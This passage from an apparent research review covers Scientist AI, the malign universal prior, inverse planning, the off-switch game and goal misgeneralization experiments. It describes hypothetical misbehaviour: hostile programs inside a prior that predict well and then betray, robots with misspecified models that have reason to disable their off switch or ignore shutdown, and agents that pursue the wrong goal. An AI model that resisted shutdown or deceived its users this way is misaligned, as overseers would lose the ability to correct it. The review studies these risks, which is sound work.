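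The predictor is a neural network, but its variables are statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". It estimates how probable one statement is, given others. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might account for the answer, and the predictor estimates their probabilities too. People can therefore read the variables and some of the reasons, but not the calculation that produces each probability, so Scientist AI is easier to read than an ordinary network but harder than an explicit model. Wentworth's naming problem still applies, since the network might use a sentence to represent something other than its meaning. Bengio and colleagues expect consistency across paraphrases, translations and contradictions to prevent this, and they propose tests of whether it does.

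Before training, a step called contextualisation separates claims from facts. If a tenant writes that the side door is always open, the dataset records that the tenant wrote this on a certain date. The claim itself becomes a separate variable with an unknown truth value. The Explainer has to consider it as one possible reason for the message, perhaps along with the tenant's wish to get a parcel sooner. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as facts. The predictor should then learn to explain what people write rather than imitate it, and so avoid picking up their aims. But the paper gives only the requirements contextualisation must meet, not a finished algorithm.

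The training also has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never favours a predictor because of what its answers would cause. Suppose the predictor forecasts which doors will be locked, and the caretaker locks doors to match the forecasts. If developers kept whichever version proved most accurate in use, they could end up selecting one that makes its own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore train and select the predictor on a fixed dataset. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, but those effects never change its training score.

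The formal definition of this property uses rearrangements of possible futures that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its rearranged version alike. In one example, a number moves left or right at each step, and the published forecast influences the odds of each move. Swapping left and right is an allowed rearrangement, so a predictor that the swap leaves unchanged can't steer the number to +5 from both sides unless it treats −5 in the same way. It could still steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the situation has.

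A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much giving the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm, which are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If the limit is a rise of 1, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, because the log-odds would rise by about 1.1. The guardrail does respond to consequences, but through a written rule that people can audit.

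### What the safety theorem proves

The main safety result, Theorem 5.26, concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit, compared with never answering. For any step of training, the theorem states that

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The researchers group randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

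The theorem assumes that a finite C exists, and the proof is then a few lines of algebra. The bound is reassuring only if C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove. They expect C to be small because, under consequence-invariance, training has no direct signal that leads towards dangerous predictors. R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

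They say that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example has the same weakness as the robot's two readings, because a predictor that generally underrates slow manipulation could make all 10,000 mistakes through that single flaw. Such predictors would count towards R, and nobody knows how common they are. Red teams could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

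The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior, which the predictor only approximates. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, a predictor can be safe by this measure and still cause harm. The paper doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to later work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for the public, gives the same limits but also calls the system "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier AI. The theorem doesn't support that claim, because a monitor has to detect real hazards, including those missing from its data.

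### Agents inside the prior

Both of Bengio's proposals try to approximate an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so a flaw in that ideal would matter even if the engineering were perfect. Paul Christiano described a possible flaw in the essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The universal prior, which AIXI uses, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that reasoners elsewhere use the universal prior. They could try to influence those reasoners by controlling the part of their own universe that a short program would read as its output. They would predict a reasoner's observations correctly until it trusted the program's predictions, then give a false prediction that served their own aims when an important decision came up.

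The beings' theory could outweigh the honest one despite being more elaborate. The honest program has to contain the laws of our universe and also an address that picks out one data stream, such as this robot's camera, from everything else in it. The beings can aim for data streams that important decisions depend on, so their program may not need to include that address. If their program were 30 bits shorter overall, it would start with about a billion times the weight of the honest one. Evidence wouldn't correct this, because the two programs make the same predictions until the moment of betrayal.

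In the Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If such an agent were the best explanation of the data, people could find it by asking the predictor for its explanations. The predicted harm would also be high, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This works for a malicious agent in the world the predictor describes, such as a thief in the building. It doesn't seem to address Christiano's concern about agents inside the program that generates the predictions, because those agents would choose to predict no harm. The paper also argues that programs capable of coordinated harm should be a small part of a broad prior. But their weight matters relative to that of the honest program, which may also be very small.

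The 2024 bound offers a better defence because it uses the most pessimistic theory on the list. If the true theory predicts harm and is still on the list, the bound will reflect that harm even when a hostile program predicts safety. Hostile programs could still cause false alarms by predicting harm. If they had a billion times the prior weight of the true theory, α would have to be below about 5 × 10^−11 for 95% confidence. With α that low, the system would keep so many theories that it might never approve anything.

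Others reply that no real computer could run a program that simulates a universe, so the problem arises only for an idealized system that nobody can build. This makes the literal scenario unlikely in practice. The reply may not hold for a very capable predictor, which might reason about what such beings would do without simulating them. No experiment has tested any of this, and the argument depends on rough guesses about the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

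Designers can avoid the problem by using a prior over a restricted set of programs. The handwriting learner of Lake and colleagues can only represent pen strokes, so its hypotheses can't include a hidden civilisation. A restricted modelling language could protect a delivery robot or a power grid controller in the same way, but it would increase the risk of misspecification. Scientist AI can't be restricted like this because its designers want it to consider any hypothesis that people can express in language or code.

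## Inferring people's goals: limits in theory and results in experiments

With inverse planning, an assistant can infer a person's unwritten goals by finding which goal would make their actions sensible. The calculations are simple enough to do by hand, so it is easy to see where they go wrong.

### A tenant in a corridor

Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel for a tenant and sees her walking along a corridor. She may be going to the post room (goal A) or the bike store (goal B), and the robot wants to meet her there. If g is a goal, aᵢ is her i-th action and sᵢ is the situation in which she takes it, then

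P(g | a₁ … aₜ) ∝ P(g) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g), with the product running over i = 1 to t.

Each goal starts with a probability of 0.5. Each step she takes has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B. After two steps the weights are 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 and 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045, so the post room (A) has a probability of 0.88.

The 0.8 and 0.3 have to come from a model of how people choose. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, use a common one called Boltzmann rationality:

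P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, g))

Here Q is minus the number of steps she needs to reach the goal if she starts with action a, and β measures how reliably she picks the action that needs the fewest steps. If turning west would add two steps to her walk to the post room, a β of 0.69 makes east four times as probable as west, which gives east its probability of 0.8. To find Q, the robot has to plan her route to every goal on its list, using its own world model. An error in the list, in β or in the world model can therefore make the robot infer the wrong goal.

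### A goal missing from the list

Now suppose the tenant is going to the laundry (goal C), which is just beyond the post room, and the designers left it off the list. Every step towards the laundry is also a step towards the post room, so each step still has a probability of 0.8 under goal A, the post room. After five steps the robot assigns the post room a probability of 99%, and it waits there while she walks past. If the list had included the laundry, with an equal prior and a probability of 0.9 per step, the robot would have assigned only 36% to the post room and 64% to the laundry after five steps.

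The posterior compares the listed goals only with one another, so a goal can get a probability near 100% even if it explains the behaviour badly. If the tenant takes two actions that each have a probability of 10% under A and 1% under B, the probability of A rises to 99%.

Designers can guard against this second case by adding a goal called "something else", with a prior of 5%, under which she is equally likely to take any of four actions. After four of those surprising actions, this goal's probability reaches 80%, and the robot can ask her where she is going. But this doesn't help in the laundry case, because her steps look normal for someone collecting her post.

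### Behaviour that fits every goal

A complete list of goals wouldn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't separate what a person wants from how well they pursue it using behaviour alone, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

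Take a courier who tries every door, even when the sensor reads "locked", and only then takes the detour.

| What the courier wants | How the courier chooses | What a robot with the same goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| To deliver quickly | Plans well, but underestimates how often doors are locked | Point out the locked doors |
| To deliver slowly | Always picks what serves this goal worst, with the same blind spot | Suggest the longest route |
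| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing in particular |
| To try doors, for its own sake | Makes no mistakes | Find more doors to try |

All four descriptions predict the same behaviour, so watching the courier for longer won't help distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that if every reward function remains possible, no choice is safe. Whatever a helper does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

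A preference for short explanations does not pick out the sensible one, though people who work on program induction might hope it would. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a plain description of that behaviour. The fixed routine and the love of trying doors add only a few symbols to such a description, so they are among the shortest explanations available. The sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias as well, such as how much seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation that the courier wants to deliver slowly is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is about equally long.

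One weakness of this argument is that an explanation's length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could encode the true explanation in a single digit. The claim that sensible explanations are long also rests on psychology, not proof. But the main objection is that people constantly infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone.

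An inverse planner contains normative assumptions that people can read and dispute. Making β positive assumes that people tend to do what serves their goals, which rules out the explanations that the courier plans against his own wishes or wants nothing. It doesn't rule out the explanation that he loves trying doors, because a courier with that goal would be acting perfectly rationally. Only restricting the possible goals can rule that out, for example with a list that doesn't include trying doors for its own sake. A short list excludes absurd explanations, but it can also leave out a real goal, as it did with the laundry.

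### Small errors in the model of the person

Any model of how people choose will be at least slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much this can distort inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two reward functions picked at random are about 0.5 apart.

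The discount rate sets how much less a person cares about later rewards. Their most surprising result is that if the learner's value for this rate is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one.

For example, a bank offers a customer £4,500 now in exchange for £5,000 in a year. She would enjoy the visit, which is worth £3 to her. She values money a year away at 0.901 of its present value, so the repayment is worth £4,505 to her today. The trip would leave her £2 worse off, so she stays at home. A learner that assumes 0.9 values the repayment at exactly £4,500, which makes the loan neutral, and wrongly infers that she dislikes visiting the bank. With larger sums, an even smaller error would lead to the same mistake. The proof uses this kind of pair, a gain followed by a loss that exactly cancels it at only one discount rate.

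Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for errors in the learner's model of what actions cause. In a crude example, the courier walks up to a locked door with a key in his pocket, and a robot that models the door as impossible to open may infer that he likes standing in front of it. Even a slight error in the observed behaviour can completely reverse the inferred preferences, because someone who barely prefers tea to coffee behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers coffee.

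An error in β is much less serious. It makes the inferred rewards too large or too small but doesn't change their ranking. In the corridor, doubling β would raise the probability the robot assigns to the post room after two steps from 0.88 to 0.97, so it would infer the same goal with more confidence.

These are all worst-case results. A single bad pair of reward functions can void a guarantee, and the bank example depends on two large sums that almost cancel. Designers could rule out such cases by considering only simple reward functions, provided that the true one is among them. Still, an earlier paper by the same team, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes the standard models of choice as misspecified in most applications, so large errors are a practical concern. The theorems don't establish how often such errors occur, so experiments have to measure that.

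### An agent that lets people stop it

A wrong inference about people's goals does less harm if they can stop the agent before it acts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Off-Switch Game* that uncertainty about a person's goals can give an agent a reason to let that person switch it off.

In the off-switch game, a robot with a plan can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows whether the plan is good.

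Suppose the delivery robot is choosing whether to leave a parcel on a doorstep. It assigns a 70% probability that the customer would value this at 10 points, and a 30% probability that she would value it at −15 because rain would ruin the contents.

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait, if the customer always decides correctly | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
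| Wait, if she decides wrongly 20% of the time | 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 4.5 = 4.7 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot gains because it learns about the plan from the person's decision. If lightning switched robots off at random, waiting would score between 0 and 2.5, and the robot would do better to act at once.

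The robot's willingness to wait depends on how confident it is. In the table, waiting is best as long as the customer errs less than 39% of the time. If the robot were 99% sure that the plan was good, it would wait only for a customer who erred less than 1.5% of the time. For a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

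Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan of value U, and π′, the slope of π, shows how closely her decisions track the plan's value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random.

A machine is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the same formula applies to a robot that is mistakenly confident. Designers can't fix this by making every robot extremely unsure, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants does its job worse, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

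Later papers generalised the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Even then, uncertainty may not be enough, as the doorstep example shows.

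### When the robot's model of people is wrong

Suppose the designers forgot about rain. The robot believes the doorstep plan is worth either 4 or 10 points, with no hypothesis under which the plan is bad. If the customer switches it off, the robot can interpret this only as a mistake. It therefore expects that waiting can only lose points, which gives it a reason to disable the switch. This is the same problem as in the missing laundry example, except that now the customer can't correct the error either.

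*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes this argument for assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a payoff that only the person knows, and the off-switch game is a small example. The paper shows that a sign error in the machine's representation of the reward can lead it to ignore a shutdown command, and argues that many other modelling errors could do the same. One safeguard is to let the machine act on its own plan only if its model has accurately predicted people's instructions so far. That would stop a robot whose customer keeps objecting for reasons it can't represent. But the safeguard is software that relies on a model, so a programmer's error could break it too.

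*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot whose model lacks a feature people care about obeys less than it should, while a robot whose model has extra, irrelevant features obeys more. Designers who are unsure whether a feature such as rain matters should therefore include it. The paper also found that a robot that acts on its single best estimate of a person's preferences copes well when it misjudges how rational that person is. Such a robot should nearly always obey a person's first order, so if it is inclined to refuse that order, it can infer that its model is missing something.

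Deference also depends on whether the robot has other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. If it could read the customer's messages, for instance, it wouldn't need her decision. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this warning and lists it alongside the requirements of calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. A customer who is away at work may stop the robot because the forecast said rain, when the robot can see that the sky has cleared. She is perfectly rational, but a robot that can't tell her about the weather has a reason not to defer to her.

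Some researchers would rather not rely on a machine's uncertainty about its goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when a machine should call on limited human oversight, without trying to learn what the person wants. It also describes a 2025 framework by Nayebi that ranks an agent's objectives in strict order and provably satisfies criteria for accepting correction, without requiring the agent to doubt its goals. This seems a sensible direction, since people will most need a working off switch when the machine is both confident and wrong.

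### People who plan badly

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who defended readable programs in the debate over Wentworth's post, has co-written four experimental papers on inverse planning. The earliest, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), replaces the Boltzmann model, which treats mistakes as random slips. People often fail because they didn't think far enough ahead, so in the new model a person searches for a plan until a limited budget runs out, follows the partial plan, and then searches again.

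The resulting program, SIPS, keeps a set of guesses about someone's goal and current plan. It extends a guessed plan only when new actions go beyond it, which saves a lot of computing. In one task, a character in a maze tries to collect one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The character may waste a key on the nearest door and never reach the gem, but a person watching can usually tell which gem it wanted.

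Eight people judged ten recorded runs through such mazes, including six runs with detours or failures. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the main baseline, a form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that assumes random slips. When a character turned back to fetch a key it had missed, the baseline treated this as a slip and kept favouring the wrong gem. None of the methods used a language model.

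A larger test used simulated characters. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, given three quarters of a run.

| Task | Goals on the list | SIPS | Baseline | Baseline that saw the runs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

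The baseline's 33% and 5% are no better than guessing. It had to compute the best actions in a huge number of situations before it could infer anyone's goal, and in the larger tasks it didn't finish. When it could focus its computation on the situations in the recorded runs, it beat SIPS at this stage in all four tasks. So the table is stronger evidence for SIPS's speed than for its model of human error. The human judgments are better evidence for that model, although they came from only eight people.

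The experiment also tested SIPS when its assumptions about behavior were wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had five people play two of the games, and SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time for gems and 73% for words. For characters that behaved exactly as SIPS assumed, it did so 73% of the time for gems and 87% for words. In the worst mismatch, the characters estimated their distance from the goal much more crudely than SIPS assumed, and accuracy on words fell to 43%. These losses are far smaller than those in Skalse and Abate's worst cases, but SIPS knew the rules of each game exactly, and the true goal was always on a list of three or five.

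### Stories and ambiguous instructions

People usually describe situations in words, which an inverse planner can't process. In NIPE, a language model (GPT-3.5) turns each sentence of a short story into code that describes a map, a rule or an action, and an inverse planner then calculates the probability of each goal.

Ying and colleagues tested NIPE on 18 stories about a game show in which a contestant, Alice, is trying to reach one of three trophies. They asked 46 people to rate how likely each trophy was to be her goal. NIPE's answers correlated with the average human ratings at 0.927. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 0.658 when it answered the same questions directly, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.100.

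The language models did worst when a story contained an unusual rule or required spatial planning. GPT-4's answers had almost no correlation with people's in stories where a key opens only doors of a different colour. In another story, Alice starts three steps north of the silver trophy and five steps north of the bronze one, then walks four steps south. People and NIPE chose bronze as her goal, but both language models favoured silver, which she had already walked past.

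These scores measure agreement with people's guesses, which may be wrong. The language models received no examples and no prompt to reason step by step, while NIPE's translator received two or three worked examples for each story.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, moved from watching people to helping them. Their assistant, CLIPS, assumes that a person has a plan for them both and mentions only part of it. If someone walks towards the yellow gem and asks for "the red key" when there are three, CLIPS infers which one fits a sensible plan and fetches it. It uses a language model only to estimate how likely someone with a particular plan would be to use those words. The models used were curie and davinci-002, two older OpenAI models.

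CLIPS also avoids an error that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found in earlier work on cooperation. An assistant that treats its own actions as evidence of the person's goal may infer, from the fact that it hasn't moved yet, that the person wants something that needs no help. CLIPS avoids this by deleting the probability of the assistant's own action from the formula. With an explicit method like this one, anyone who knows probability theory can find the faulty term and see what removing it will do.

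The main test had 30 problems with four gems. A hundred people each judged 15 of them. The language-model baseline was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

| Method | Probability given to the true gem | Share of the chosen help that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 83% |
| CLIPS, ignoring the person's actions | 0.55 | 90% |
| CLIPS, ignoring the instruction | 0.31 | 43% |
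| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% |

With four gems, guessing would score 0.25, so GPT-4V did little better than chance. It was given only the last frame of each animation, while people saw the whole animation. CLIPS was also given the exact rules of the game in code. In another 25 problems set in a simulated home, with 6 to 12 possible tasks, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the version that ignored actions. GPT-4V was not tested on these problems.

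CLIPS was also usefully cautious. When someone asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both of the gems the person might want. This caution came from choosing the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals the person might still have, without a separate rule about caution.

### Whether the advantage has lasted

These experiments tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4V, which are now outdated. None included a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A few lines of working would probably have prevented GPT-4's mistakes about coloured keys and trophies already passed. The results (0.927 against 0.658, and 0.74 against 0.29) are therefore not evidence that structured inference is more accurate than the language models of late 2026. The gap may have closed or reversed.

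Some of NIPE's advantage doesn't depend on accuracy. It reports a probability for each trophy and stores the rule about keys as a line of code, so someone inspecting it can change the rule and predict the effect. A reasoning model's written working may look similar, but nothing guarantees that the model's answer follows from it. However, NIPE's answer depends on GPT-3.5 translating the story correctly. Ying and colleagues reject translations that fail automatic checks, such as code that won't run, but a rule can run and still be wrong.

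### From short lists to open-ended goals

CLIPS considers every goal on its list, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't work when there are too many goals. Another of their papers, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), addresses this problem. In its experiment, people watched someone stack lettered blocks to spell a word and tried to guess the word. It could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 candidates.

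The program uses a simple statistical model of spelling to propose words that would complete the letters stacked so far. Inverse planning then discards words that would make the stacking foolish. If the blocks show "ink", the program may propose "pink". If the person then puts a T on top of the P, the spelling model alone would keep suggesting "pink", but inverse planning makes it very unlikely, because someone spelling it would now have to take the T off again.

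A hundred people took part, each seeing 8 of the 16 scenarios. The researchers scored how far each method's guesses overlapped with people's, with 1 being a perfect match. The combined program scored about 0.35 while tracking only two guesses at a time. Checking every word in the dictionary scored 0.31, and the spelling model alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other. The differences are modest, but the combined program was about as accurate as the full search and used far less computation. The comparison didn't include a large language model.

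Absolute accuracy was low. The program gave the true word an average probability of only 0.15 to 0.18 over each scenario, including the early moments when nobody could know the answer. The "open-ended" goals were also still limited to words in a dictionary, so the list would not have included the goal of someone sorting the blocks by colour, just as it did not include the tenant's goal of going to the laundry.

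A large language model could propose a much wider range of goals, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned to draw on such models. The language model could suggest the laundry even if no designer had thought of it, and the inverse planner could reject suggestions that don't fit what the tenant did. But this combination would also reopen the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, since the language model could propose that the tenant was trying doors for its own sake. The short list left such goals out, whereas now the prior would have to make them unlikely. That prior would probably come from the language model, where people can't easily inspect it.

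Assistance games are also no longer limited to short lists of possible goals. Finding the best way to help someone with a hidden goal is extremely hard in general, even when actions have fully predictable effects. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system, as the first scalable approach to assistance games. AssistanceZero helped effectively in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and the results suggested that assistance games may have advantages over the usual training of language models on human feedback.

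A set that large must be built by combining small choices, since nobody could write it out. Ten kinds of block in each of 400 places would be enough. The designers still decide what the small choices are. If every goal is an arrangement of blocks, the set doesn't include the goal of a player who would rather build the house herself.

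## Experiments on behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Nobody can test a delivery robot in every building where it will work, so good behaviour in testing is useful only if it continues in unfamiliar conditions. A system can fail there in two ways. It may lose its skill, like a robot that drives in circles in a strange lobby, or it may keep its skill and pursue the wrong goal, like the robot that learned to head for blue doors. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the second failure may be more dangerous, because an incompetent agent causes accidents while a competent one can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes. Experiments therefore need to measure skill and goals separately, but most measure only skill.

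### A coin that was always on the right

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained a neural network on the game's pixels. Each level had a different computer-generated layout, so the network couldn't memorise a route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

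The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and going right had both earned full reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them. *CoinRun* (2023) reran the experiment, and its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

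The network had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and having a coin present made no clear difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times. This suggests the actor had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

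Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Both changes are easy to make, but designers have to know which coincidence in the training levels to remove. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training was consistent with either the colour or the shape being the goal.

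To tell whether an agent was pursuing the wrong goal or had lost its skill, they used a form of inverse planning. It compared how well the agent's path fit the pursuit of some goal with how well it fit a fixed set of responses. In a small grid, an agent that walked to the goal's old location was rated 99.99% likely to be goal-directed, while one that got stuck after its starting point changed was rated 7% likely. The calculation needs a list of possible goals, which was easy to make here because every goal was a square in the grid.

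### Breakout with the paddle moved

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested an explicit model on variations of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The system learns small cause-and-effect rules called schemas. Each schema predicts one fact about the next moment, such as a change in the ball's position, when certain conditions hold now. The system adds a rule only if the predicted fact followed every time those conditions held in its data. To plan, it picks a future reward and works backwards through the rules to find actions that would cause it.

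The experiment compared the system with A3C, a method for training an end-to-end network by trial and error. Neither system received extra training on the altered games.

| Altered game | Schema Network | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.42 | 0.60 | 11.10 |
| Wall across the middle | 35.22 | 9.55 | 8.00 |
| Target bricks that reappear in random places | 21.38 | 6.83 | 6.88 |
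| Three balls to keep in the air, no bricks | −0.11 | −39.35 | −17.52 |
| Good bricks on one side, bad ones on the other | 5.77 | −3.80 | 1.55 |

The designers gave the Schema Network a list of objects instead of an image, with every part of every brick, wall, ball and paddle labelled. One version of A3C received similar information as extra layers of its image, so it had much of the same help with perception. But it lacked the Schema Network's built-in assumptions that effects depend on nearby objects and that the same conditions always have the same result.

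A3C may also have had too little practice. It trained on 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the 200 million that researchers commonly use for Atari games. Kansky and colleagues don't give its score on the ordinary game, so we can't tell from the table how much of its skill it lost. However, their reporting favoured A3C in the first four games, where they averaged its best two runs out of five but all five runs of the Schema Network.

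The last row comes closest to testing whether a system learned the right goal. In training, six colours of brick earned a point and two lost a point. The bad bricks were scattered at random in training but filled one half of the screen at test time. The Schema Network aimed for the half with the good bricks, while A3C showed no preference. Scores varied widely from game to game, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points. The test was easier than CoinRun in one respect, because the random layouts in training had already shown that a brick's position didn't matter.

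### Ninety games written in one language

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent called EMPA that learns a new video game by working out a description of the types of object, how they move, what happens when two types touch, and what ends the game. For example, the player might win when no blue objects are left. EMPA scores possible descriptions with Bayes' rule. It seeks out and touches objects whose effects it hasn't yet learned, and it plans by simulating the game under the most probable description.

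EMPA and 300 people played 90 games, with about 20 people per game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a door. Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency by combining the share of levels won with the number of steps taken. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22.

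Each game had four to six levels with the same rules and new layouts, so the later levels also tested transfer. In one game, the player has to catch butterflies before they touch all the cocoons. DDQN could win the first four levels within 20,000 steps, but a small change in the obstacles kept it from winning the fifth, even after a million steps. EMPA won all five in under 1,000 steps.

EMPA also touched deadly objects only a handful of times, while DDQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them. But EMPA still learns what most objects do by touching them. This is acceptable in a game, which can be restarted after a fatal mistake, but a delivery robot couldn't explore a hospital the same way.

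EMPA's designers gave it a lot of built-in knowledge. It received the objects and their locations as symbols, and it described the games using part of the language they were written in. With ten types of object, it could choose among more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ descriptions, but these were very likely to include a good one. DDQN had no such language and no planner. Tsividis and colleagues say they didn't intend DDQN as a baseline and used it only to measure how much built-in knowledge could help. They leave open whether EMPA's approach would work in environments that fit its language less well.

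The language restricts goals too. EMPA can represent winning or losing only as the number of some type of object reaching zero. In CoinRun, it could therefore learn "win when the coins are gone" but not "win at the right-hand end". It would probably learn the right goal in CoinRun, because its designers chose a language that can't express the wrong one. If a game's goal were to reach the right-hand end, the same restriction would prevent EMPA from learning it.

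Later systems replaced this special language with ordinary code. WorldCoder (2024) writes a model of its environment in Python. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* (Rodionov, 2026), WorldCoder revises the program whenever it contradicts what the agent has seen, and then plans with it. PoE-World (2025) divides the model into many small programs and multiplies their predictions. This took the approach beyond grid worlds to the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, including levels the system hadn't seen. Both systems start from a description of the objects rather than raw pixels, so they don't show how a learner would find the objects itself.

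### Familiar games made easier

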